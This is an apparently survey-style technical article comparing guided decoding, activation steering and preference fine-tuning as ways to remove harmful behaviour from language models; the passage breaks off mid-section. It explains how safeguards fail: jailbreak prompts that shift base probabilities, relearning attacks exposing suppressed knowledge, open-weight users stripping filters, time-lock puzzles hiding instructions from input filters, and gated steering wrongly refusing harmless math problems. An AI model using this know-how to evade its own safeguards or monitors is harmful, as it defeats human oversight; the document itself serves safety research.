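# Guided decoding, activation steering and fine-tuning compared as ways to remove harmful behavior from language models

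## The three methods and what counts as removing a behavior

A language model learns from large amounts of text, and some of what it absorbs is unwelcome, such as insults, slurs and facts that would help someone build a weapon. Guided decoding, activation steering and fine-tuning are three ways to reduce such output in an existing model. They act at different points in the process that turns a prompt into text, which explains many of their strengths and weaknesses.

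### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities (this step is called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

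P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent facts, describes what happens in a single step. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector the output of an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network, which processes each position separately. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

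Activations are different for every text. The weights, which are the numbers inside the attention components and the other matrices, stay fixed while the model runs, and only training changes them.

Guided decoding uses a second model or classifier (the discriminator) to adjust the next-token probabilities during generation, without changing the main model's weights. Activation steering adds or removes a chosen direction in the activations while the model runs, and this change propagates through the later layers to the logits. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, for instance on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

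The three methods overlap. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) tested PPLM as a decoding method, although PPLM uses a discriminator to alter the model's activations. Other methods fine-tune the weights specifically to shift activations. *K-Bench* (2026) makes a more useful distinction for this comparison, between methods that update weights and methods that intervene only while the model runs. According to *K-Bench*, run-time methods preserve general ability but may suppress the visible output while leaving the underlying representation intact.

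### Less often, never in testing, or gone

When researchers say they have removed a behavior, they can mean different things. The model may show the behavior less often. It may have stopped showing it under every prompt the testers tried, which is suppression. Or the capability may be gone from the weights, so neither a clever prompt nor a little retraining will bring it out.

Attempts to remove toxic language mostly make it less frequent. Gehman and colleagues collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had models continue each one 25 times. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the harmless openings. Further training on non-toxic text lowered this to 23%, which is a real improvement but doesn't count as removing the behavior.

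Full removal is also hard to define for toxicity. Toxicity is a way of speaking, and a model that can write a convincing quarrel or explain why a remark is offensive already has most of the abilities it needs to speak that way. Deleting the bad words would not be enough. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) collected 274,186 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups, and 98.2% of them contain no profanity or slurs.

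Hazardous knowledge is information, so it makes sense to ask whether a model has it. How often the model gives the dangerous answer is a poor guide, because if it does so one time in a hundred, a patient attacker who can check the answers will ask a hundred times. A model that always refuses also looks much the same from outside as one that never learned the facts.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that separates the two. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Call the correct answer Y, the original weights θ, and the weights after treatment U(θ). The treatment has removed the fact if and only if

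I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In plain terms, suppose the founding had happened in 1949 and the model had learned that date. After a successful removal, the weights should not be predictably different from the ones we would get in our own world.

Guided decoding and run-time steering cannot remove knowledge in this sense, however good their test results. They leave the weights unchanged, so U(θ) is just θ, and the weights still reveal as much about Y as before. Fine-tuning could remove knowledge, but whether it does is an empirical question, and there are reasons for doubt. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (training meant to delete knowledge), Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) examined gradient ascent, which runs the usual training objective in reverse on the unwanted text. They found no theory guaranteeing that it removes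 anything and concluded that in practice it works as suppression. Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments also suggest suppression rather than removal.

Ren and colleagues use a more lenient goal, which is that the treated model's outputs should match those of a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Any of the three methods could in principle meet this goal, since it concerns only outputs. Ren and colleagues also argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial deployments. That seems right where a company runs the model on its own servers, but much less so once the weights are public.

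Some experiments support treating toxicity and knowledge differently. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The resulting models lacked the knowledge and were unusually slow to acquire it under hostile fine-tuning. Other groups had filtered out toxic or generally harmful text instead, and their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the results differ because a propensity such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can catch. They also found that filtering gives incomplete protection, because a model without the facts can still use them when a user supplies them in the prompt.

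### What to measure

Comparing the methods requires a baseline measure of how much harmful text a model produces. For toxicity, this usually comes from RealToxicityPrompts, the sentence openings described above. Gehman and colleagues report the average score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations and the probability that at least one of them scores 0.5 or more. ToxiGen covers subtler toxicity that doesn't contain swearwords. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated 14,174 of its statements by using a form of guided decoding as an attack, combining the language model's probabilities with a classifier's to produce sentences the classifier would misjudge. Text can therefore be optimized to exploit a classifier's errors.

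Much of the older evidence relies on RealToxicityPrompts, whose scores come from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw retrained without version numbers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that rescoring the prompts with a later version cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Comparing toxicity scores across years is therefore risky, though comparing them within one study is fairly safe. Perspective API shuts down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

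Beyond that baseline, four criteria matter for the choice between methods.

**Resistance to adversarial prompts.** A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. A lot depends on what counts as harmful. Many studies counted any answer that was not a refusal, including gibberish. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, supply 313 forbidden requests in six categories, along with an automatic grader that uses this formula:

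score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer has to be usable to score well. Searching for refusal phrases overstated jailbreak success by 0.48 compared with human judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT grader was off by about 0.01. The phrase search overstated success partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse.

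A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so over-refusal needs its own test. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

**Fluency.** The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

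A perplexity of 20 means that the separate language model scoring the text was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If an intervention greatly raises the perplexity of a model's output, the text has probably become less natural. The measure is crude because dull, repetitive text can have very low perplexity. Some studies instead use MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

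The standard test of general ability is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The average score can hide large drops in individual subjects. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what they were trying to erase, fell steeply.

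**Latent capability.** The last criterion is whether an ability the model no longer shows can still be brought out. For hazardous knowledge, testing normally starts with WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It consists of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. The first version had 4,157 questions; the sizes given in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) add up to roughly 3,670. The unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

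Close to chance is still compatible with suppression, which is why researchers use relearning attacks, short fine-tuning runs that test whether the capability returns. The obvious objection is that retraining might simply teach the facts again. Deeb and Roger deal with this by splitting the supposedly forgotten facts into two sets, T and V, chosen so that knowing one set does not help anyone guess the other. They retrain on T and test on V:

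recovery rate = accuracy on V of the treated model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

If the answers in V come back, they must have been in the weights all along. A rate near 1 means the treatment hid the information. Even full removal would leave the rate above zero, because lucky guesses count as correct.

### Who is attacking

These numbers all depend on what the attacker can do. Someone using a hosted service can only send prompts. Li and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who sees the output tokens and logits but not the activations. The provider can run a discriminator or a steering vector alongside the model, and the user cannot switch it off. If the defense fails, the provider can patch the model or withdraw it.

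Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that someone who has downloaded a model's weights can trivially disable any safety tool that sits outside the model. Guided decoding and run-time steering both fail against this adversary, who can run the model without the discriminator or the steering step. Fine-tuning does better because its effects are in the weights, but the attacker can fine-tune too. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they expect that enough further training will undo the safeguards of any model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that releasing weights is irreversible, so the developer cannot recall the model.

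Some attackers fall in between because a few providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface. This gives an attacker some power over the weights, while the provider keeps control of everything around them. People who aren't attackers can also undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that benign fine-tuning, which is later training on ordinary, harmless data, can bring out harmful behavior in models that were relatively safe at release.

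## How guided decoding and preference training reweight a model's outputs

Guided decoding and preference training change a model's outputs in nearly the same way mathematically. Both multiply the probability the model already gives each possible text by a factor that is small for harmful text and larger for all other text. They estimate this factor differently, and preference training stores it in the model's weights, while guided decoding stores it separately and leaves the weights unchanged.

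### Guiding one token at a time

One way to get such a factor is Bayes' rule. Let a stand for a property we want, such as "this text is not toxic". Then

P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(a | text so far + next token)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying the factors on the right, we divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The base model supplies the first factor, and a discriminator has to supply the second. The discriminator must judge unfinished text for every candidate token at every step.

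In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) train a classifier to predict whether a text will have a desired property once it is finished, not whether it is objectionable so far. They take finished texts with known labels and give every opening fragment the label of the whole text. In one test the model had to end a line of verse with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables it wrote "pretty", which left room for "clear". Predicting the outcome should also help against toxicity, since a harmless word can lead into an insult, but Yang and Klein tested only verse, topic and formality. To save time, they score only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. They acknowledge that FUDGE can't guarantee the property, because the classifier only estimates the probability that the finished text will have it.

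Running a classifier on every candidate is slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, get around this by using a small language model as the discriminator. They fine-tune it to take a label as part of its input, so that it can predict the next token of a toxic text or of a non-toxic one. Running it once with each label gives two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into

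P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

Suppose the text so far is equally likely to be toxic or non-toxic, and an insult has probability 0.001 under the non-toxic label and 0.009 under the toxic one. Choosing the insult would lower the probability that the text is non-toxic from 0.5 to 0.1. GeDi can make this calculation for every possible next token with two runs per step, one for each label, while an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each of 20,000 or more tokens. Krause and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 model took 0.060 seconds per token alone and 0.095 seconds with GeDi.

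GeDi departs from Bayes' rule in three ways. Krause and colleagues raise the discriminator's probability to a power greater than 1. A power of 2, for example, turns the 0.1 above into 0.01. They also adjust for the length of the text and delete some of the worst-scoring tokens outright. They describe these steps as heuristics that worked well but may not be optimal.

DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, works directly on the logits. It needs two extra language models: an expert, fine-tuned on non-toxic comments, and an anti-expert, fine-tuned on toxic ones. At each step

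new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

where α sets the strength. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with base logits 2, 1 and 0, and let the first token be harmful. Suppose the differences between expert and anti-expert are −1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. At α = 1 the new logits are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and at α = 2 they are −1, 2 and 1. Softmax turns them into these probabilities:

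| α | Harmful token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.259 |

The second token stays about 2.7 times as likely as the third because the difference between the expert and anti-expert is the same for both of these harmless tokens. If the expert and anti-expert assigned identical probabilities to all three tokens, the output probabilities would not change, and the harmful token would stay at 0.665. The reduced risk of 0.035 applies to a single step. If the same choice came up 20 times in a text, at least one harmful token would appear about half the time.

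Subtracting the anti-expert's scores from the expert's cancels most of the bias toward the vocabulary of online comments, which both models learned from their training data, and leaves largely the difference in toxicity. GeDi benefits from the same cancellation. Liu and colleagues also discard the base model's unlikely tokens before adding the correction, since otherwise a token that makes no sense in context could be chosen merely because the anti-expert gives it a low score. They chose α = 2 for toxicity after examining how much fluency suffered at different strengths. Because DExperts needs only the base model's output scores, they could also apply it to a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned the top 100 tokens at each step.

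### Editing activations and rolling back text

In PPLM, the hybrid method mentioned earlier, the discriminator acts on the model's cache, which stores vectors computed from earlier tokens. The attention components use these vectors to predict the next token. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attach a small classifier to the model's internal state. Before the model produces each token, they adjust the cache slightly 3 to 10 times. Each adjustment follows the gradient of the classifier's log-probability, the direction of change that would most increase the desired property. To reduce toxicity, they use a toxicity classifier and move the cache in the opposite direction from the gradient.

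PPLM uses a classifier's gradients to recalculate its change to the activations for each token, unlike steering with a direction chosen in advance. Without constraints, the gradient steps soon produce unnatural text that the classifier wrongly scores as having the desired attribute. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalize departures from the original model's predictions and blend the original probabilities back in before sampling. Computing the gradients is slow, and PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token in the GeDi paper's timings.

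These methods adjust every token of every answer, even when the request is harmless. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by subtracting the logits of an "uncensored" version from the model's own. At full strength, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

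This is weaker evidence against guided decoding than it looks. At full strength, Hu and colleagues' formula subtracts all of the uncensored model's logits from the standard model's. Where the two models agree, the result is close to zero for every token, so the method effectively picks words at random. DExperts instead adds the difference between an expert model's logits and an anti-expert model's logits to the base model's, so the base model's choice stays the same where the expert and anti-expert agree.

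CARE leaves innocent answers alone by intervening only when it detects harmful text. It holds the newest tokens (40 in the main experiments) in a buffer before showing them to the user. After every 20 tokens, a safety classifier called a guard model checks the request and the answer so far. If it flags the text, the software deletes the buffer, restores the model to its earlier state and generates that stretch again, up to five times. The regeneration can use any guided decoding method. Hu and colleagues prefer to have the model write a short criticism of its own answer, starting with an apology, and continue from there. This lowered the share of harmful answers to 4.53% with far less damage to quality.

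CARE works only as well as its guard detects harm. If the guard flags a harmful passage more than 40 tokens after it starts, the beginning is already on the user's screen.

### The distribution that training and decoding both aim for

Preference training begins with people choosing between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores an answer y to a prompt x, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Maximizing the reward alone would be a mistake. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution would put all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away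 from the original model:

J(P) = average of r(x, y) under P − β × KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is the base model, P is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/P₀) over texts drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

This objective has an exact solution. Define

P*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

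where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(P*/P₀) + β log Z. Putting that back into the objective, the P₀ terms cancel and leave

J(P) = β log Z − β × KL(P ‖ P*)

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is largest, at zero, when P equals P*. So P* is the only optimum. By the same algebra, any other distribution falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to its KL divergence from P*, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also shows.

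Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this solution into the training method DPO. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to estimate. They start from a standard model of human choice, Bradley-Terry, in which the probability that a person prefers answer w to answer l is σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Substituting the expression for r above, the term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

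loss = −log σ( β log[P(w | x)/P₀(w | x)] − β log[P(l | x)/P₀(l | x)] )

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. With β at 0.1, fitting a pair on which 90% of people agree requires the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's to increase by a factor of about 3.5 billion, but the rejected answer's probability is still above zero.

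GeDi and FUDGE have the same target in a special case. Bayes' rule for whole texts is P(y | a) ∝ P₀(y) × P(a | y), which is P* with the reward set to β log P(a | y). The remaining question is how a decoder that picks one token at a time can sample from a distribution over whole texts. It can if it uses the right weight for each unfinished text. Let W(prefix) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might complete that prefix, and choose each token according to

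P*(token | prefix) ∝ P₀(token | prefix) × W(prefix + token)

At each step, dividing by the total means dividing by W(prefix). When we multiply the steps together, every intermediate W appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels, leaving P₀(y) × exp(r/β)/Z, which is P*. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) proves this for step-by-step generation in general, and *PITA* (2025) uses it for language models. A decoder with a perfect guide would thus produce the same distribution of answers as a perfectly trained DPO model. For FUDGE, W(prefix) is the probability that the finished text will have the property, which its classifier estimates.

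Real guides fall short of this in various ways:

- **Judging fragments with the wrong tool.** Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, criticize an earlier method that scored partial answers with a reward model trained only on complete ones. Finishing the answer for every candidate token would be more accurate but very slow. They train a reward model that scores each token instead, and prove that scores of this form can represent any reward over whole answers. Their decoder then normalizes at every token, while P* has one constant for the whole answer, so a small mismatch can remain even if the scores are right.
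- **Averaging the wrong quantity.** Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a guide to predict the average reward, where the exact weight requires the average of exp(r/β). Suppose half of a prefix's completions are harmless with reward 0 and half are harmful with reward −5, and β is 1. The exact weight is about 0.50, but exponentiating the average reward gives 0.08. Their rule is the exact optimum for an objective applied token by token, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF and DPO.
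- **Looking one step ahead.** Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, build a discriminator from the model's own activations and add its score to the logits. They prove that this is optimal for the next token considered alone. DExperts has the same form, with α in the place of 1/β. Neither result covers whole texts.

DPO is also inexact, because it trains on a limited set of prompts and answer pairs, and nothing forces the trained model to match P* on unfamiliar prompts. RLHF isn't exact either, because practical algorithms optimize substitutes for the objective above, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

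Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a bad target and approximating a good one badly. If the reward fails to penalize politely worded racism, replacing DPO with guided decoding won't help, because both methods approximate the same faulty target. If the target is good but the guide misjudges unfinished text, a better guide or a trained model might solve the problem. DPO stores its change in the model's weights, so it adds no computation per token, while a guide's strength is easy to adjust.

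### Prompts that undo the reweighting

The formula for P* also shows what reweighting cannot do. Give harmful answers a reward of −5 and all other answers 0, and set β to 1. The odds of a harmful answer then shrink by a factor of e⁵, about 148. If an ordinary prompt gives the base model a 10% chance of answering harmfully, the new chance is

0.10 × e⁻⁵ / (0.10 × e⁻⁵ + 0.90) ≈ 0.07%

That looks very safe, but if someone finds a prompt that raises the base model's chance to 99%, the same formula gives about 40%. The reweighting is as strong as before, and only the base model's chance has changed.

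This calculation assumes that the reward for harmful text is the same whatever the prompt. A discriminator that takes the prompt as input could penalize harmful text more heavily when the prompt looks suspicious, and a reward of −10 would reduce the chance of a harmful answer from 40% to about 0.4%. But if the discriminator works poorly on an unfamiliar style of prompt, or that style is far from anything in the DPO training data, the effective penalty might shrink to −1, and the chance would be 97%.

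No finite reward reduces the probability of a harmful text to zero. A reward of minus infinity would, and so would deleting tokens, as GeDi does. But to remove all harmful text, both methods need a discriminator that recognizes every instance of it.

Do prompts that raise the base chance so far always exist? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that they do, under certain assumptions. They write the model's distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

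P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

Here w is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. Every sentence of a prompt is evidence about which component the text comes from, in the same way that a few lines of a letter tell us something about who wrote it. A sentence typical of the bad component multiplies its odds by about e^d, where d measures how different the two components are. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt of

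(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

sentences is enough to bring the whole model's average behavior within ε of the bad component's guaranteed level of badness.

The prompt length needed to elicit a bad behavior grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the bad component's starting weight, so making the behavior much rarer gives little protection. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and d, the amount each prompt sentence adds to the component's log odds, at 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 10, the bad component starts with a weight of two in a billion, and two sentences bring it to even odds. Training that made the behavior another thousand times rarer would add less than one sentence to the required prompt. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/d sentences. A fixed safety prompt at the start does somewhat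 better, because the attack's length has to grow in proportion to the safety prompt's.

The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad under every prompt and that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. It also treats the prompt and answer as a single text from one distribution, which suits a fine-tuned model with fixed weights. In guided decoding, an external discriminator can respond to the prompt in ways the mixture doesn't describe, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Wolf and colleagues don't analyze activation steering either, but they end by recommending methods of that kind.

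Their experiments support the mechanism, with some caveats. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show an unwanted behavior and prompted the original model with text from the copy. The original began showing the behavior after roughly three sentences, close to the prediction, and a safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviors tested were attitudes, such as anti-immigration views. Dangerous technical instructions could be harder to elicit this way, since the model also has to know the facts.

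### When a filter cannot recognize harm

Wolf and colleagues' result concerns the model, but the classifier that screens prompts or answers may also be a weak point. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no efficient filter works.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns filters that read the prompt. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to write but take a set amount of computation to solve. They construct a language model that looks for such a puzzle hidden in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt, solves it and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is considerably faster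 than the model, and that there are many innocent prompts to hide among. In two further versions, the attacker shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key. These versions also rule out slower filters, provided they run in polynomial time and so can't break the encryption.

A separate theorem covers filters that read the answer, including filters that run for longer than the model itself. It depends mainly on the assumption that harm is hard to recognize. The proof defines harm by a hidden message in the text, and neither the model nor the filter can consult the "harmfulness oracle" that decides whether a text is harmful. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, so the theorem has little bearing on insults and slurs. It is more relevant to cases like their example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding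 certain clients.

Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may be contrived. Their theorems show that no filtering method can work for every possible model, which leaves open how well filters work on the models people actually use. They conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, but their proofs show only that external filters can fail, not that fine-tuning or any other internal method would succeed.

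Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that, for ordinary models too, some harmful answers must always get past the filter. They assume that training leaves every previously possible answer possible, and that a filter can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt. Their conclusion holds for a filter that has to release one of the model's answers, because every answer it samples might be harmful, but the argument does not apply to a filter that can withhold all of them.

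In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.2 3B fell from 42% with one sample to 28% with 16 samples, and then only to 26% with 64. Chance can't explain this plateau, because if each answer to a prompt had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, 16 in a row would be harmful about once in a million tries. Either some prompts make the model answer harmfully almost every time, or the filter often fails to select a harmless answer when one is available. The filter scored answers by keywords, and Dutt and colleagues report that many of the harmful answers it let through presented the material as education or analysis. They also used keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful, so the percentages are rough.

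## How steering and representation-level training change a model's internal states

Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, unlike guided decoding and DPO. Most steering methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as refusal or truthfulness corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space. If that is right, moving an activation along this direction should strengthen or weaken the concept without changing much else.

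### Finding a direction

The usual recipe takes two sets of examples and subtracts one average activation from the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions. To each question they append either the answer letter that shows a behavior or the letter that shows its opposite, so the two texts differ in a single token. They record the activation a at that token in one chosen layer and average the differences over all n questions:

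v = (1/n) × Σ [a(question, answer showing the behavior) − a(question, opposite answer)]

To steer refusal with contrastive activation addition (CAA), Panickssery and colleagues subtract a model's activations on text that complies with a request from its activations on text that refuses it. Both texts contain the same question, so its subject largely cancels. While the model writes its answer, they add a multiple of the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt. CAA worked best around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The examples of refusing and complying separate cleanly from about layer 10, so a vector from a much earlier layer would probably not capture the behavior. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.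 Larger multiples made the text visibly worse, so the researchers kept the multiples small.

A direction can also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and turns it into a probability. The weights themselves form a vector. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained one probe for each attention head, the parallel units that make up an attention component, to tell true answers from false ones in LLaMA-7B. The best head's probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others did no better than guessing. Inference-time intervention (ITI) leaves the weak heads alone. In the best ones, 48 in the main setting, it adds

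α × s × d

where d is the chosen direction, s is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α sets the strength.

The probes were good at finding the right heads but less good at supplying the steering direction d. Li and colleagues scored answers for being both true and informative. The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's own weights and 42.3% with the difference of means. The probe's weights probably did worse than the difference of means because a probe picks whatever separates the two sets of examples most cleanly, which may be a feature that later layers hardly use. Adding the difference of means moves a false answer's activation toward those of true answers. These experiments tested truthfulness, but a direction that detects harmful text well could also steer poorly.

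### A two-dimensional example

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how the variants differ. Suppose activations average (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference of means is (2, 0).

Subtracting (2, 0) moves a typical harmful prompt to (1, 1), where the harmless ones are. It also moves a harmless prompt to (−1, 1), where the model may never have been during training. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a main limitation of CAA, noting that a fixed addition doesn't adjust for how much of the behavior is already present.

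Projection does take account of it. With r as the unit vector (1, 0), it computes

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Removing the activation h's entire component along r moves both prompts to (0, 1). Adding back the average component of harmless prompts along r then moves both to (1, 1), where the typical harmless prompt started.

A gate can also spare harmless prompts, for example by subtracting (2, 0) only when the first coordinate is above 2. The harmless prompt then stays where it is, but so does a disguised harmful prompt at (1.2, 1). Lowering the threshold to 1.1 would move that prompt, but also any harmless prompt whose first coordinate is 1.3. A soft gate, which subtracts a fraction of the vector that grows smoothly with the first coordinate, hardly helps. The last row of the table uses the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 2))), where x is the first coordinate.

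| Operation | Harmful (3, 1) | Harmless (1, 1) | Disguised harmful (1.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−0.8, 1) |
| Project out the first coordinate | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Project, then restore the harmless average | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Subtract only above 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.2, 1) |
| Subtract a smoothly varying fraction | (1.24, 1) | (0.76, 1) | (0.86, 1) |

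Projection with the average restored seems to work best, since it handles even the disguised prompt. But it gives every prompt the same first coordinate, so later layers can't use that coordinate to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the coordinate tracks how toxic the coming text will be, fixing it at one value should make the text milder. If it tracks whether the request is dangerous, and the model's refusals depend on it, fixing it could make the model comply. Work on refusal therefore often uses two directions, one to detect a harmful request and another to push the model toward refusing.

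Some methods rotate the activation instead of shifting it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes angular steering, which rotates the activation within a chosen plane without changing its length. One variant rotates only activations that already point toward the target feature.

### Steering only when a condition holds

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built the standard gated method, known as CAST. It uses a condition vector c, extracted from harmful and harmless prompts, and a behavior vector v, extracted from refusing and complying answers. Both are the first principal component of the activations, meaning the direction along which the two sets of examples vary most. The update is

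h′ = h + f × α × v

where f is 1 if the similarity between h and its projection onto c passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A search over the training prompts chooses the threshold, the layer and even whether f should switch on above or below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the check takes place at layer 7. There CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones went from 1.0% to 2.4%. Adding the refusal vector without a gate increased refusals of both kinds.

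The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the instruction collection that also supplied the harmless training prompts, so this was an easy test of the gate. The boundary that worked for these prompts failed for a different sample of harmless ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems and found 0% accuracy on every model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, and the model refused to solve them.

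*C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that the official CAST software saves computation by checking the condition only while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt looks harmless but the answer turns harmful halfway through, this check comes too early to catch the harm.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, check every token. At each steered layer, a small classifier estimates the probability g that the current activation belongs with undesired text, and the new activation is

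(1 − g) × original activation + g × steered activation

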